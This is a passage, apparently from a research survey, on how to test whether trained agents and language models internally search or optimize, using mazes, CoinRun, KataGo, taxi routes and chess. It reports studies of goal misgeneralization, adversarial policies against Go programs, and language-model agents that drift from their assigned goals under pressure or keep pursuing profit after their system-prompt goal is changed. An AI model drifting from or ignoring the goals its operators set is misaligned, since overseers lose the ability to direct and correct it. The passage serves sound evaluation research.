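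A stronger design would leave some combinations out of training. Training might include swapped destinations when *a* is better, but never when *b* is better. A planner that tracks destinations and rewards separately can combine them and choose A in the missing case, while a network that relies on stored responses has no response stored for it. A guess would still be right half the time, so a larger version would be more informative. Four actions and four places can be paired in 24 ways, and any of the four places can be the best one, which makes 96 combinations. The experimenter could train on half of these and test on the rest, where a guess would be right only a quarter of the time.

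Even this design would not establish search. A network could store which action recently led to each place and retrieve the one that led to the best place, without comparing alternatives. Ruling this out requires at least one more step between the choice and the reward, and a change that affects the middle of the route. The correct first action should be one that has not yet led to the reward in that episode, so that the network has to combine two pieces of information it acquired separately.

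The experimenter also has to decide whether to signal the change to the agent. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* tested an artificial agent on a version with signalled swaps. With a signal, the agent doesn't have to discover the swap, so a failure is less likely to reflect slow learning. But if the same signal appeared in training, the agent could have learned a separate set of responses for it.

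### Disturbing an artificial agent mid-episode

Artificial agents allow cleaner experiments than animals do. A tester can freeze the weights, run the agent to some point in an episode, and save the state of the environment and the network. The tester can then run one copy undisturbed and others with different changes, so any difference in behaviour must come from the change or from randomness in the agent's choices.

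The simplest disturbance is a push, in which the tester replaces the agent's next few actions with random ones and records whether it still reaches its usual outcome. Recovery is very weak evidence of search, even though it looks purposeful. An agent whose policy depends only on its current observation applies its rule wherever the push leaves it. If the rule is "in this corridor, go north", the agent resumes its journey from any point in the corridor, without holding a goal or any record of the push. Training usually involves some random actions, so the agent will often have already acted from the places a small push can reach. If optimizers and heuristic systems both recover 95% of the time, seeing an agent recover does not change the odds that it is one rather than the other.

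A block can reveal more if the tester places it as Tolman and Honzik did, so that it closes both the agent's preferred route and its second choice. The agent should be able to see the block from the fork, and the tester should score its first choice there, because an agent that runs into the wall and then tries other directions may only be following a rule for obstacles. Suppose that, in comparison systems of known design, planners take the open route on 80% of such trials and rule-followers on 20%. If the agent was equally likely to be either, seeing it take the open route once raises the odds that it is a planner fourfold, to a probability of 80%. A single success on one maze should count for less if a simple rule would also choose the open route.

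Revaluing the outcome takes more preparation, because an agent with frozen weights must be able to detect the change. Many agents never observe their reward during an episode. If the tester secretly sets the reward for an exit to zero, such an agent will keep going to that exit whether or not it plans. Even the recurrent network in *Learning to reinforcement learn* performed at chance once the researchers removed reward from its inputs. A fair test might use an agent that has learned, over many episodes, that a display shows the changing values of a red and a blue exit. The tester would let the agent learn which corridor leads to which exit, change the display, and then record which corridor it enters.

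The particular change must be absent from training, but the walls, routes and outcomes that make up the test should be familiar. If many training mazes had a wall at the same fork, training would have tuned a response to that wall, and the test would measure how well the system had learned that response. The parts should be familiar because a system that had never seen a wall might fail only because it could not recognize one.

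A recurrent agent can still learn during the test when its weights are frozen. Wang and colleagues' network learned from rewards through its activations alone. Such an agent could gradually adapt to a changed outcome, as a habitual rat would if its lever still delivered pellets. The tester can avoid this by withholding the outcome after the change or scoring only the first choice.

### Goal drift in language-model agents

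Language-model agents receive many of their goals as written instructions, so an experimenter can change a goal by changing the text. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied whether such agents keep to a goal over long tasks. Each agent managed a simulated stock portfolio. Its system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of its context, contained one of two goals, maximizing profit or minimizing carbon emissions, which required investing in different stocks.

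In one experiment, emails and news articles pushed the agent towards a competing goal without directly ordering it to switch. The drift score measured how far the share of its budget that the agent invested according to its original goal fell compared with an undisturbed run. If it invested 80% correctly without pressure and 60% with it, the drift score was 0.2. When the prompt simply stated the goal, agents told to maximize profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those told to minimize emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. A more forceful prompt that told the agent to ignore the competing goal greatly reduced drift.

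In another experiment, the agent first pursued profit as a temporary means to reducing emissions, then had to recognize that this phase was over and return to its main goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so almost perfectly even after 64 steps of pursuing profit, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16. Switching goals was harder than resisting pressure. Arike and colleagues suggest this is because an agent can resist pressure by copying its own earlier responses, but must depart from them to switch goals.

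The researchers tested this explanation by editing the agent's history. When they replaced the profit phase with a single token repeated to the same length, most agents drifted much less, so context length did not explain the drift. When they replaced the agent's past responses with meaningless strings, drift rose with the number of examples, which suggests that agents were imitating whatever pattern filled their context. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

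In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure experiment on models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found essentially no drift over 30 steps. They then had the models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure on their own, generally continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. An agent's persistence under pressure had therefore depended partly on whether the earlier actions it was continuing had followed the assigned goal.

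Menon and colleagues also ran a test that comes close to revaluing a goal mid-episode. After an agent had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote its original system prompt to call for lower emissions, without retraining the agent or telling it about the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, although the version of Sonnet that reasons in writing before it acts usually switched. A failure to switch is hard to interpret, because the model may have missed the edit, or it may have noticed the conflict and given more weight to the record of its earlier actions.

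Some of the errors look more like the result of separate rules than of pursuing one objective. Arike and colleagues found that after longer profit phases, agents were more likely to keep old stocks they should have sold than to buy the wrong new ones. When Menon and colleagues had one model take over from another, several models likewise invested each new budget correctly but kept earlier holdings. A system that scored whole portfolios against its goal should have sold those holdings. However, some models did better when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks they already held, so some of the errors may have occurred because the models misunderstood the task.

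Passing these tests is weak evidence of internal search, because a model could pass by linking "minimize emissions" in its prompt with a rule for buying low-emission stocks. Such a model would switch stocks as soon as the prompt changed, without comparing portfolios. Arike and colleagues make no claims about their agents' internal states, and they studied only goals given in a prompt. An experimenter who suspects that training has given a model a goal cannot revalue that goal by editing the prompt, and would first have to find out what the goal is.

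## Placing the system in unfamiliar situations

To find out what goal training has given an agent, a tester can put it in a situation that training never included, where the possible goals call for different actions. In the maze whose exit was always in the top right corner, the tester could move the exit.

The agent may still find the exit, cross the maze efficiently to the empty corner, or wander without reaching either. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the efficient trip to the wrong place goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a different goal. They call the wandering a failure of capability generalization.

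### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues ran their best-known experiment on CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left, has to avoid obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. During testing, the researchers put it in a random place that the agent could reach. The trained agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles and enemies.

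An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident, so the raw success rate is misleading. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels. A program that chose at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The small difference may be due only to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agents became much more likely to seek it out in testing. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere.

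Agents in other games also learned substitutes for the intended goal. Agents trained to reach a yellow diagonal line later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and chose the gem 89% of the time. In another game, agents earned rewards for opening chests, which used up one key each. Keys were scarce in training, and when the researchers made them plentiful, the agents went out of their way to collect them all before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. A mouse trained to find cheese in the corner of a maze kept going to the corner after the researchers moved the cheese.

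### A wrong goal or a plain rule

The CoinRun agent might represent the objective "get as far right as possible" and choose the moves that best achieve it. It might equally follow rules such as "run right" and "jump when something is in the way". Both descriptions predict that it will pass the coin, so the result is only weak evidence for one over the other.

Training had produced a value function alongside the policy, and its estimates were highest just before the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. If the agent had been choosing moves to reach the situations with the highest estimated value, it should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. It went straight through in all 114 cases. This is evidence against the policy representing that objective, though it could represent a different one.

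A more informative level would force the agent to go left before it could get further right, for example to get around a barrier it could see from the start. An agent following a rule to run right would get stuck against the barrier. An optimizer could take the detour if training had taught it to move left. The crude program's success shows that ordinary levels seldom require such a detour.

Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization, and that goal misgeneralization can occur without it. They also formally define goal-directedness by whether some reward function explains the agent's path better than an arbitrary fixed policy does. In a small grid world, this method gave a policy that headed for the goal's old location a probability above 99.9% of being goal-directed, and gave about 7% to one that got lost from a new starting point. The calculation uses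 only the path, so a rule that always leads to the old location would get the same score as a search that produces the same path.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to a trick

Programs known to search can also lose competence in unfamiliar situations, although such a loss looks like a clearer sign of heuristics. KataGo, a superhuman program for the board game Go, uses Monte Carlo tree search guided by a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from each position. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

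In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses one move before the capture. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned this strategy from the adversary's games and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

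In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined three defences. The first came from KataGo's developers, who had added ring positions to its practice games. For the second, Tseng and colleagues put KataGo through nine rounds of training against adversaries that were also improving. For the third, they built a program around a vision transformer, a different kind of network, in case KataGo's original design was causing the blind spot. Training against a particular attack largely stopped that attack, but new adversaries beat all three programs. The table shows the results by number of visits, a measure of how much the program searches before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that, at 4,096 visits, the original KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

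| Program under attack | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Original KataGo | Original ring attack | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo of December 2023, trained on ring positions | New trick without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo of May 2024, trained on ring positions | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Final attacker from those rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
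| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision-transformer program | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

More search almost eliminated one attack on the nine-round program, but the original KataGo remained vulnerable even at ten million visits per move, which take over an hour on good home hardware. This is probably because search compares positions using the network's estimates, which are faulty until the search looks far enough ahead to reach the capture.

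Someone who knew KataGo only from these defeats might wrongly conclude that it did not search. A failure in an unfamiliar situation is therefore weak evidence against search, unless the tester has checked that the system can evaluate the situation correctly. KataGo's developer suggested that the network had learned a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large groups. If so, KataGo's explicit search relies on a heuristic to score the positions it reaches.

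### Taxi routes and hidden maps

KataGo's programmers supplied the rules of Go, so its search can work out the position after each move. A network without such help needs a transition model, an internal representation of each action's result, before it can compare plans by their consequences. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested for a transition model using taxi rides in Manhattan. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next turn from the origin, the destination and the turns so far.

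A network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of the new journeys it attempted. But when each turn it chose had a 1% chance of being replaced with another legal one, forcing a detour, the share of valid rides fell from 99% to 69%. With a 10% chance, it fell to 8%. For a network trained on random walks through the city, 97% of rides were valid even when half its turns were replaced.

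Vafa and colleagues also checked whether the networks treated equivalent situations alike. Two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination should allow the same continuations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shortest-route network scored 0.10 and the random-walk network 0.50, although nearly every turn they predicted was legal. Legality is a weak test because a program can make legal moves without knowing the current position. In a version of Connect Four with columns 1,000 spaces high, choosing columns blindly gives a legal move in over 99% of positions.

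The researchers concluded that neither network had recovered the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found that the random-walk network had recovered it. They could read the taxi's current position from the network's activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they edited the activations to encode a different intersection, the network usually chose the move that led from there to the goal. In the shortest-route network, only 12.7% of intersections reached the same accuracy.

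Beckmann and colleagues traced the random-walk network's errors to it losing track of its position on the map. The representations of thousands of intersections overlap, and the signal for the current one weakens when a ride is long and the destination is still far. Such moments made up 0.1% of training but 5.4% of the test rides. When the researchers continually strengthened the correct position signal, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. As with KataGo, poor performance in unfamiliar conditions had hidden something the system had.

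Beckmann and colleagues found that this network favours turns that are legal at the current intersection, and that a "goal compass" favours turns towards the destination. Removing the compass left the turns legal but made the network much worse at reaching distant destinations. Neither mechanism compares routes, so having a map does not make the network an internal optimizer. A network can navigate a large city with an accurate map and what amounts to a rule of thumb.

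Another way to look for a world model is to see what a network learns easily. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained a network on small artificial datasets that fitted a proposed world model, then compared its extrapolations. They should follow that model's structure if the network has absorbed it. A network trained on planetary orbits predicted the orbits well, but its extrapolations implied a nonsensical law of gravitation.

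A network may fail this test because it has learned a different model from the one the tester had in mind. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that transformers given only two past observations represented forces, as in Newton's account of orbits, while those given 100 represented the shape of the whole ellipse, as in Kepler's. Both descriptions predict where a planet will go next, but only Newton's would help answer a question about forces.

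### When competence guarantees a world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently general agent must contain a transition model. The theorem covers agents that can take on different goals. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the lift, then press the button", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth *n* is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.

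The environment must have a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, with at least two actions and probabilities that do not change over time. The agent must observe the state fully and choose its actions without randomness. For every goal up to depth *n*, where *n* is greater than 1, its chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. Take any action in any state, and let *p* be the true probability that it leads to some particular next state. An observer can then work out an estimate $\hat p$ using only the agent's choices under different goals, and the error satisfies

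$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}}$$

For a true probability of 0.7 and a depth of 101, the error is at most 0.065 for a perfect agent and at most 0.092 for an agent with half the best possible chance of success.

In the proof, an observer makes the agent bet. Suppose a push opens a sticky door 70% of the time. The observer offers the agent two ways to succeed. It can step left and then push the door 100 times, succeeding if the door opens at most *k* times. Or it can step right and do the same, succeeding if the door opens more than *k* times. A competent agent steps right when *k* is 50 and left when *k* is 90. Its choice switches when *k* is near 70, so the observer can infer roughly how often the door opens.

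Real agents rarely meet a guarantee covering every goal. In Richens and colleagues' experiments with 20 states and five actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, but the recovered models were still accurate on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act randomly or see only part of their surroundings. For random agents, this version requires *δ* to be below one half. The depth condition matters more, because Richens and colleagues proved that nothing about the transition probabilities can be recovered from an optimal agent that pursues only the immediate results of its next action.

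The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the information in a transition model, but as Richens and colleagues note, it does not show that the agent uses that information to plan. A table listing the right first step for every bet about the door would reveal the same 70%, even though whoever compiled it did all the planning. The number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so such a table soon becomes impractical, which is a reason to expect a very general agent to use some compact procedure. That procedure might be search, or it might combine a map with rules of thumb, as in the taxi network.

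The theorem also concerns new goals in a familiar environment. Adapting to a changed environment can require further knowledge of what causes what, so an agent may meet all the theorem's conditions and still fail when the tester changes its environment.

### What an observer can predict outside the tested range

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how well an agent's past behaviour predicts its choices in a new environment if the tester already knows that the agent is an optimizer. They assume that the agent picks whatever is best according to its internal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's decisions in training.

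Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. Among the 40% of patients with a certain blood pressure, A works for everyone and B for half. The AI then has to treat patients whose blood pressure a second drug has fixed at that level. Treatment A looks like the obvious choice, but the other 60% of patients never had that blood pressure naturally, and they might respond differently once the drug changes it. If *Δ* is the advantage of A over B in the AI's own model, the known patients contribute 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the others could add or subtract up to 0.6:

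$$-0.4 \le \Delta \le 0.8$$

Both choices are therefore consistent with everything the observer has seen. If the AI picks B, it might seem to have lost its competence or to be pursuing another goal, when it has only filled a gap in its knowledge differently than the observer would.

Predictions of an agent's behaviour improve when the changed condition was common in training, or when the observer has seen the agent in several related environments. They get worse if the agent may have learned a substitute for the intended goal. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns only that some part of the environment has changed, and nobody specifies how, any decision is consistent with its past behaviour. A tester who makes a drastic, unexplained change therefore cannot predict what an optimizer would do, or treat a surprising choice as evidence that the system is not an optimizer.

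### How far to shift, and how to check that the shift is new

The best change is usually a small one for which the rival explanations predict different behavior. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a "proxy-distinguishing" shift, in which situations that distinguish the true goal from a proxy are rare in training and common in testing. The same idea works for mechanisms, using test situations where search would produce different behavior than the proposed heuristics.

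It helps to increase the change in steps and record competence and direction separately at each one. In CoinRun, the tester could move the coin gradually away from the wall while checking that the agent still avoids obstacles. A route-finding task could use progressively longer journeys, and Sokoban could use increasingly large boards, beyond the sizes in training. A sudden collapse at one step suggests that some component has reached its limit, and the tester should find out which before drawing conclusions about search. The tester should also run a blind program, like the random right-mover in CoinRun, through the same test to measure how often it passes by luck.

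For a small agent, the tester can count how often the test conditions occurred in training. They need to be very rare, since placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels was enough to change what the CoinRun agents pursued. Nobody can reliably make such a count for a language model trained on much of the public web. If the developer allows it, the tester can search the training data for a puzzle's exact wording, but this will miss copies of the puzzle that use different names.

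Puzzles that the tester generates at random after training and keeps private are safer. For example, a world might have 20 places and five actions, with each action in each place leading to one fixed destination. Each of the 100 combinations of place and action can lead to any of the 20 places, so there are 20<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>130</sup>, possible worlds. A randomly chosen one is almost certainly new to the model. The model may still have learned shortcuts that work in most such worlds, so the tester should use only worlds where the obvious shortcuts fail.

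Two comparisons can reveal whether a test is still familiar to the model. The first uses published puzzles and new ones of equal difficulty. A much better score on the published puzzles suggests that the model remembers them. The second describes the same random world to two copies of the model, using railway stations for one and invented words for the other. A large gap between their scores suggests that the model relies on familiar associations, although strange wording can also make the task harder to understand.

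A pass is weaker evidence of internal optimization when the test may not be new to the system. Suppose that optimizers pass a new test 80% of the time and heuristic systems pass it 20% of the time, so a pass multiplies the odds that the system is an optimizer by four. Suppose also that both kinds pass 90% of the time if training covered the test. If there is an even chance that training covered it, the overall pass rates are 85% and 55%, and a pass multiplies the odds by only about 1.5.

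## Giving the system more time to think

A tester can also vary how much computation the system does before it acts, without changing the problem. The maze agent that compares routes may miss the best one if it has time to examine only two, and is more likely to find it if it has time to examine ten. An agent that follows the rule "turn towards the corner" can apply it immediately, so extra time doesn't improve its choice.

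The tester freezes the system's weights and runs it on the same problems with several different amounts of computation. For a program with explicit tree search, the amount is the number of positions it may examine before a move. For a recurrent network, it is the number of times the network applies its layers, and for a language model it is usually the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it writes before answering. The tester then plots the share of problems solved against computation, with a separate curve for each level of difficulty.

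The separate curves matter because a system that searches should improve on deeper problems as its budget grows. Suppose every position in a puzzle offers three moves. A system that checks every sequence of *d* moves has to examine 3<sup>*d*</sup> of them, which is 9 for two moves, 81 for four and 729 for six. Raising its budget from 10 sequences to 100 should help with four-move problems but make little difference to two-move problems, which it could already solve, or to six-move problems, which are still out of reach. A good search skips unpromising moves and so needs a smaller budget, but it should still solve deeper problems as the budget grows. Depth has to be measured from the puzzle itself, such as by the length of its shortest solution, and not by how often the system fails.

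### Programs known to search

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured such curves for Hex, a board game in which two players take turns placing pieces, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks using the method of AlphaZero, a program that uses a neural network to guide a tree search. When Jones varied the number of positions searched from 1 to 512, each network's strength followed an S-shaped curve.

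Training could replace search at a steady rate. For each tenfold increase in training computation, a program could play equally well with about one fifteenth of the computation during play. At a fixed strength, this means roughly

$$C_{\text{play}} \propto C_{\text{train}}^{-1.2}$$

A hundred times as much training would therefore let a program perform as well with 1/225 of the computation during play. The tradeoff ends when the search covers only a single position and the program plays its network's first guess. Jones suggests that the two kinds of computation differ so little in value because computation during play needs to improve only one decision, while training needs to improve decisions across the whole game.

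A heavily trained program may thus gain little from more search, because its first guesses are already good. More search also helps less when a program misjudges the positions it finds, as KataGo did with large rings of stones. A flat curve does not rule out search in either case.

### Maze solvers that fill in dead ends

A system that does not search can also improve when given more time. Extra rounds may act like extra layers and extract more complex features from the same input. They may also let the network's activations settle after a noisy or blank start, or carry the effects of a local rule further across the input. Researchers have studied this last effect most closely in recurrent networks that solve mazes.

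These networks receive a picture of a maze and mark the path from start to exit. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), networks trained on small mazes could solve somewhat larger ones when they ran for extra iterations. But such networks tended to "overthink", meaning that their answers deteriorated after too many iterations. To prevent this, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, showed their network the maze again at every iteration and trained it to improve on partial solutions. After training on 9-by-9 mazes with at most 30 iterations, the network solved 97% of 59-by-59 mazes. With about 2,000 iterations it solved 74% of 201-by-201 mazes, and most of its failures there were wrong by a single pixel.

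The network also recovered from interference. The researchers ran it on one maze for 50 iterations, then put the resulting activations into a network processing a second maze, and it still solved the second maze. When they moved the exit two steps closer to the start, the network corrected its answer within a few iterations.

In 2023 a researcher at FAR AI, an AI safety organization, trained a network of the same design and plotted its output after each iteration. The write-up, *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, describes a much simpler procedure than the longer search through larger mazes that the earlier results might suggest. The network seems to detect dead ends and mark them as off the path, and these marks then spread back along the corridors. At a junction, they stop until only one branch is left unmarked.

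The procedure is easy to follow by hand in the maze below, where # is a wall, S is the start, X is the exit and the other letters are open squares.

```
#  #  #  #  E  #  #
S  A  B  C  D  F  G
#  #  H  #  #  #  #
#  #  I  J  X  #  #
```

The only rule is to fill in any open square, other than S or X, that has just one open neighbour. A filled square then counts as a wall. The rule applies to every square at the same time.

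| Round | Squares filled | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | E and G | Each has one open neighbour |
| 2 | F | G has closed, which leaves only D; D itself still has two open neighbours and waits |
| 3 | D | Only C is still open beside it |
| 4 | C | Only B is still open beside it |
| 5 | None | Every open square between S and X has two open neighbours |

The squares left open, S, A, B, H, I, J and X, form the correct path. After three rounds the answer would still have included the stub at C, so the fourth round corrects it. Longer false branches take more rounds to fill, so extra time helps most on large mazes, just as it would for a searching system. But the procedure never lists two routes, measures them or chooses between them. The write-up calls the network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but the network does not meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition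 of an optimizer.

*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) compared Bansal and colleagues' network with a dead-end-filling program on 143,000 mazes. Their outputs matched 98.8% of the time, including when both were wrong. Many of the mazes had loops, which the training mazes never had. A loop has no dead end, so the program leaves all of it open, and the network did the same. The network's output on these mazes did not change after 30 iterations. A system looking for the shortest route would have left out the longer side of the loop. But every training maze had only one path, so an optimizer might equally have learned the objective "mark whatever connects start and exit", and would then have kept the whole loop too.

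The network is not a perfect copy of the program. In training, the start always had one open neighbour. When Knutson and colleagues allowed the start to have several, accuracy on 9-by-9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, although dead-end filling would still have worked. Running more iterations did not help. They also trained new networks on mazes with a few loops. These networks were much more accurate on mazes with loops but worse at extrapolating to larger mazes, and the researchers could not match them to any known algorithm.

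Settling is a plausible rival explanation for the behavior of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a recurrent network for puzzles such as Sudoku. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) found that the model's activations have several fixed points, which further iterations leave unchanged, and that some of these correspond to wrong solutions. The model stays at the first fixed point it reaches, usually the one nearest its starting state. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) found that recurrent models beat single-pass ones on Sudoku, mazes and abstract visual puzzles, but that a simpler recurrent network did about as well as the hierarchical one. The gain from iteration does not show what the iterations were doing. Probes could read some features of the puzzles from the model's activations, but deleting the directions the probes used did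 no more damage than deleting random ones.

### Strong chess without extra time

A system can also play well with no extra time. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took positions from 10 million chess games and had Stockfish, a leading chess program that searches, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. They trained a transformer to predict these 15 billion estimates. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans. The table compares it with programs that search, and with the networks from two of those programs playing their first guess.

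| Player | Search before each move | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's network alone | None | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero's network alone | None | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Largest transformer | None | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, as used for the training data | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

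Search greatly improved AlphaZero and Leela with their weights unchanged, but the transformer solved almost as many puzzles without search as AlphaZero did with it. Memorizing positions cannot explain this, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data. However, that data did contain the results of search, equivalent to 8,864 days of continuous Stockfish computation. A tester who sees strong play on problems that seem to need search should therefore check whether search before or during training could explain it.

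The "no search" description also needs qualifying, because the complete agent compares candidates one move deep. The transformer scores one move at a time, and an ordinary program runs it on every legal move and plays the one with the highest score. Programmers wrote this comparison, and the network need not contain one. The agent does not seem to follow a plan from move to move. In overwhelmingly won positions, several moves get the top score, and the agent sometimes switches between ways of winning and fails to finish the game.

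A single pass could still contain look-ahead, as Jenner and colleagues found in a related chess network. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes another network that, without search, found a famous long king march from a game by the grandmaster Nigel Short. The thinking-time test cannot show whether such networks look ahead, because they have no thinking time to vary. Training networks of different depths is a poor substitute, since each has different weights. When Ruoss and colleagues varied the depth but kept the number of weights fixed, the share of puzzles solved rose from 55% with two layers to 81% with 16, then fell to 80% with 32. Either look-ahead or better feature extraction could produce that pattern.

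### Written reasoning and silent computation

A language model can use extra computation in two ways. It can write out its reasoning, so that each new token builds on the earlier ones, or it can compute silently in the passes through its layers that produce the answer. If the model lists options in writing, judges them and picks the best, the model and its text together perform a search. The network may still be unable to do that search silently.

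An informal experiment tested this on GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, two models from 2023. Each question had several options, each with a short list of digits and a position in that list. The models had to pick the option with the largest digit at its stated position. For example, if option A is the second digit of 3, 1, 2 and option B is the first digit of 2, 3, 1, the answer is B, because 2 is larger than 1. This task is an argmax, which means computing a value for each candidate and selecting the candidate with the highest value.

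Both models did best when they could write out their working. When they had to answer with a single letter, the order of the prompt mattered. If the instructions came first, a model could work out each option's value as it read, and only had to compare the values at the end. GPT-4-turbo had some success with this, but GPT-3.5-turbo had none. If the options came first, the model had to compute and compare all the values in the last few tokens, which neither model could do.

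One explanation is that a transformer uses each layer's weights only once per token, so it would need a separate copy of the same machinery for each candidate it evaluated at that token. But GPT-4-turbo struggled to compute even one value when the instructions came last, so it may have failed before it had any values to compare. The experiment took a day and used a toy task, and it provides little evidence about the models of 2026.

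Later models can use silent computation. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had models answer mathematics problems immediately, after adding meaningless text to the prompt, such as the numbers from 1 to 300. This raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on 907 competition problems from 45% to 51%, and repeating the problem five times had the same effect. The filler contains no reasoning, so the gain must come from computation inside the network. However, scores soon levelled off, and the benefit may be confined to arithmetic. The result also doesn't indicate that the model used the extra computation to compare candidates.

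Written reasoning is easier to examine. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, had language models play four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board and used GPT-5 to turn their written reasoning into trees of the moves they considered. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, played at two levels of reasoning effort with the same weights. It considered more moves and won more games at the higher level, as we would expect from a system that searches.

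The trees showed a less impressive kind of search. Models that considered more first moves won more often. Once the researchers controlled for this, models that looked further ahead did not win detectably more. The researchers then used the trees to predict each model's choices. For every model, a formula that scored only the position right after each candidate move predicted better than one that used the whole tree. When only one formula was right, it was the first formula 1,236 times and the whole-tree formula 512 times. Deleting paragraphs from the reasoning also indicated that the models relied mainly on the shallow parts. This is reasonable evidence that the models compared several candidate moves, but that the deeper lines they wrote out had little influence on which one they played.

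### When longer reasoning hurts

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which models do worse with more reasoning. In one task, the user had an apple and an orange, and the model had to say how many fruits there were despite irrelevant statements about probabilities. Claude Opus 4 answered almost perfectly with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% when there were five distractions and the model chose how long to reason.

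That last figure is hard to interpret because the researchers got it by sampling five answers to each question and ranking them by length. A model may write more because it is already confused, in which case the length did not cause the error. With the reasoning budget set from outside, which avoids this problem, R1 showed no such decline.

In another task, the question resembled a famous puzzle such as the birthday paradox but had a trivial answer. Models often recognized the puzzle and applied its complicated solution. OpenAI's o3 did better when the researchers added distractions, apparently because these made the puzzle harder to recognize. A learned rule that responds to familiar wording would be expected to produce this pattern.

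But a search with a faulty score can also get worse with more time, so a falling curve is not strong evidence against search. Suppose 1% of the options are bad but the system mistakenly rates them above all others. A system that compares five random options will choose a bad one about 5% of the time, while one that compares 100 will do so about 63% of the time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) reports that models' errors become more incoherent as their reasoning gets longer, whereas a system that reliably searched for the wrong thing should keep making the same mistake. However, small random choices of wording also have more chances to accumulate in a long text, so this result is only weak evidence about whether the model searches.

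### The curve that would favour search

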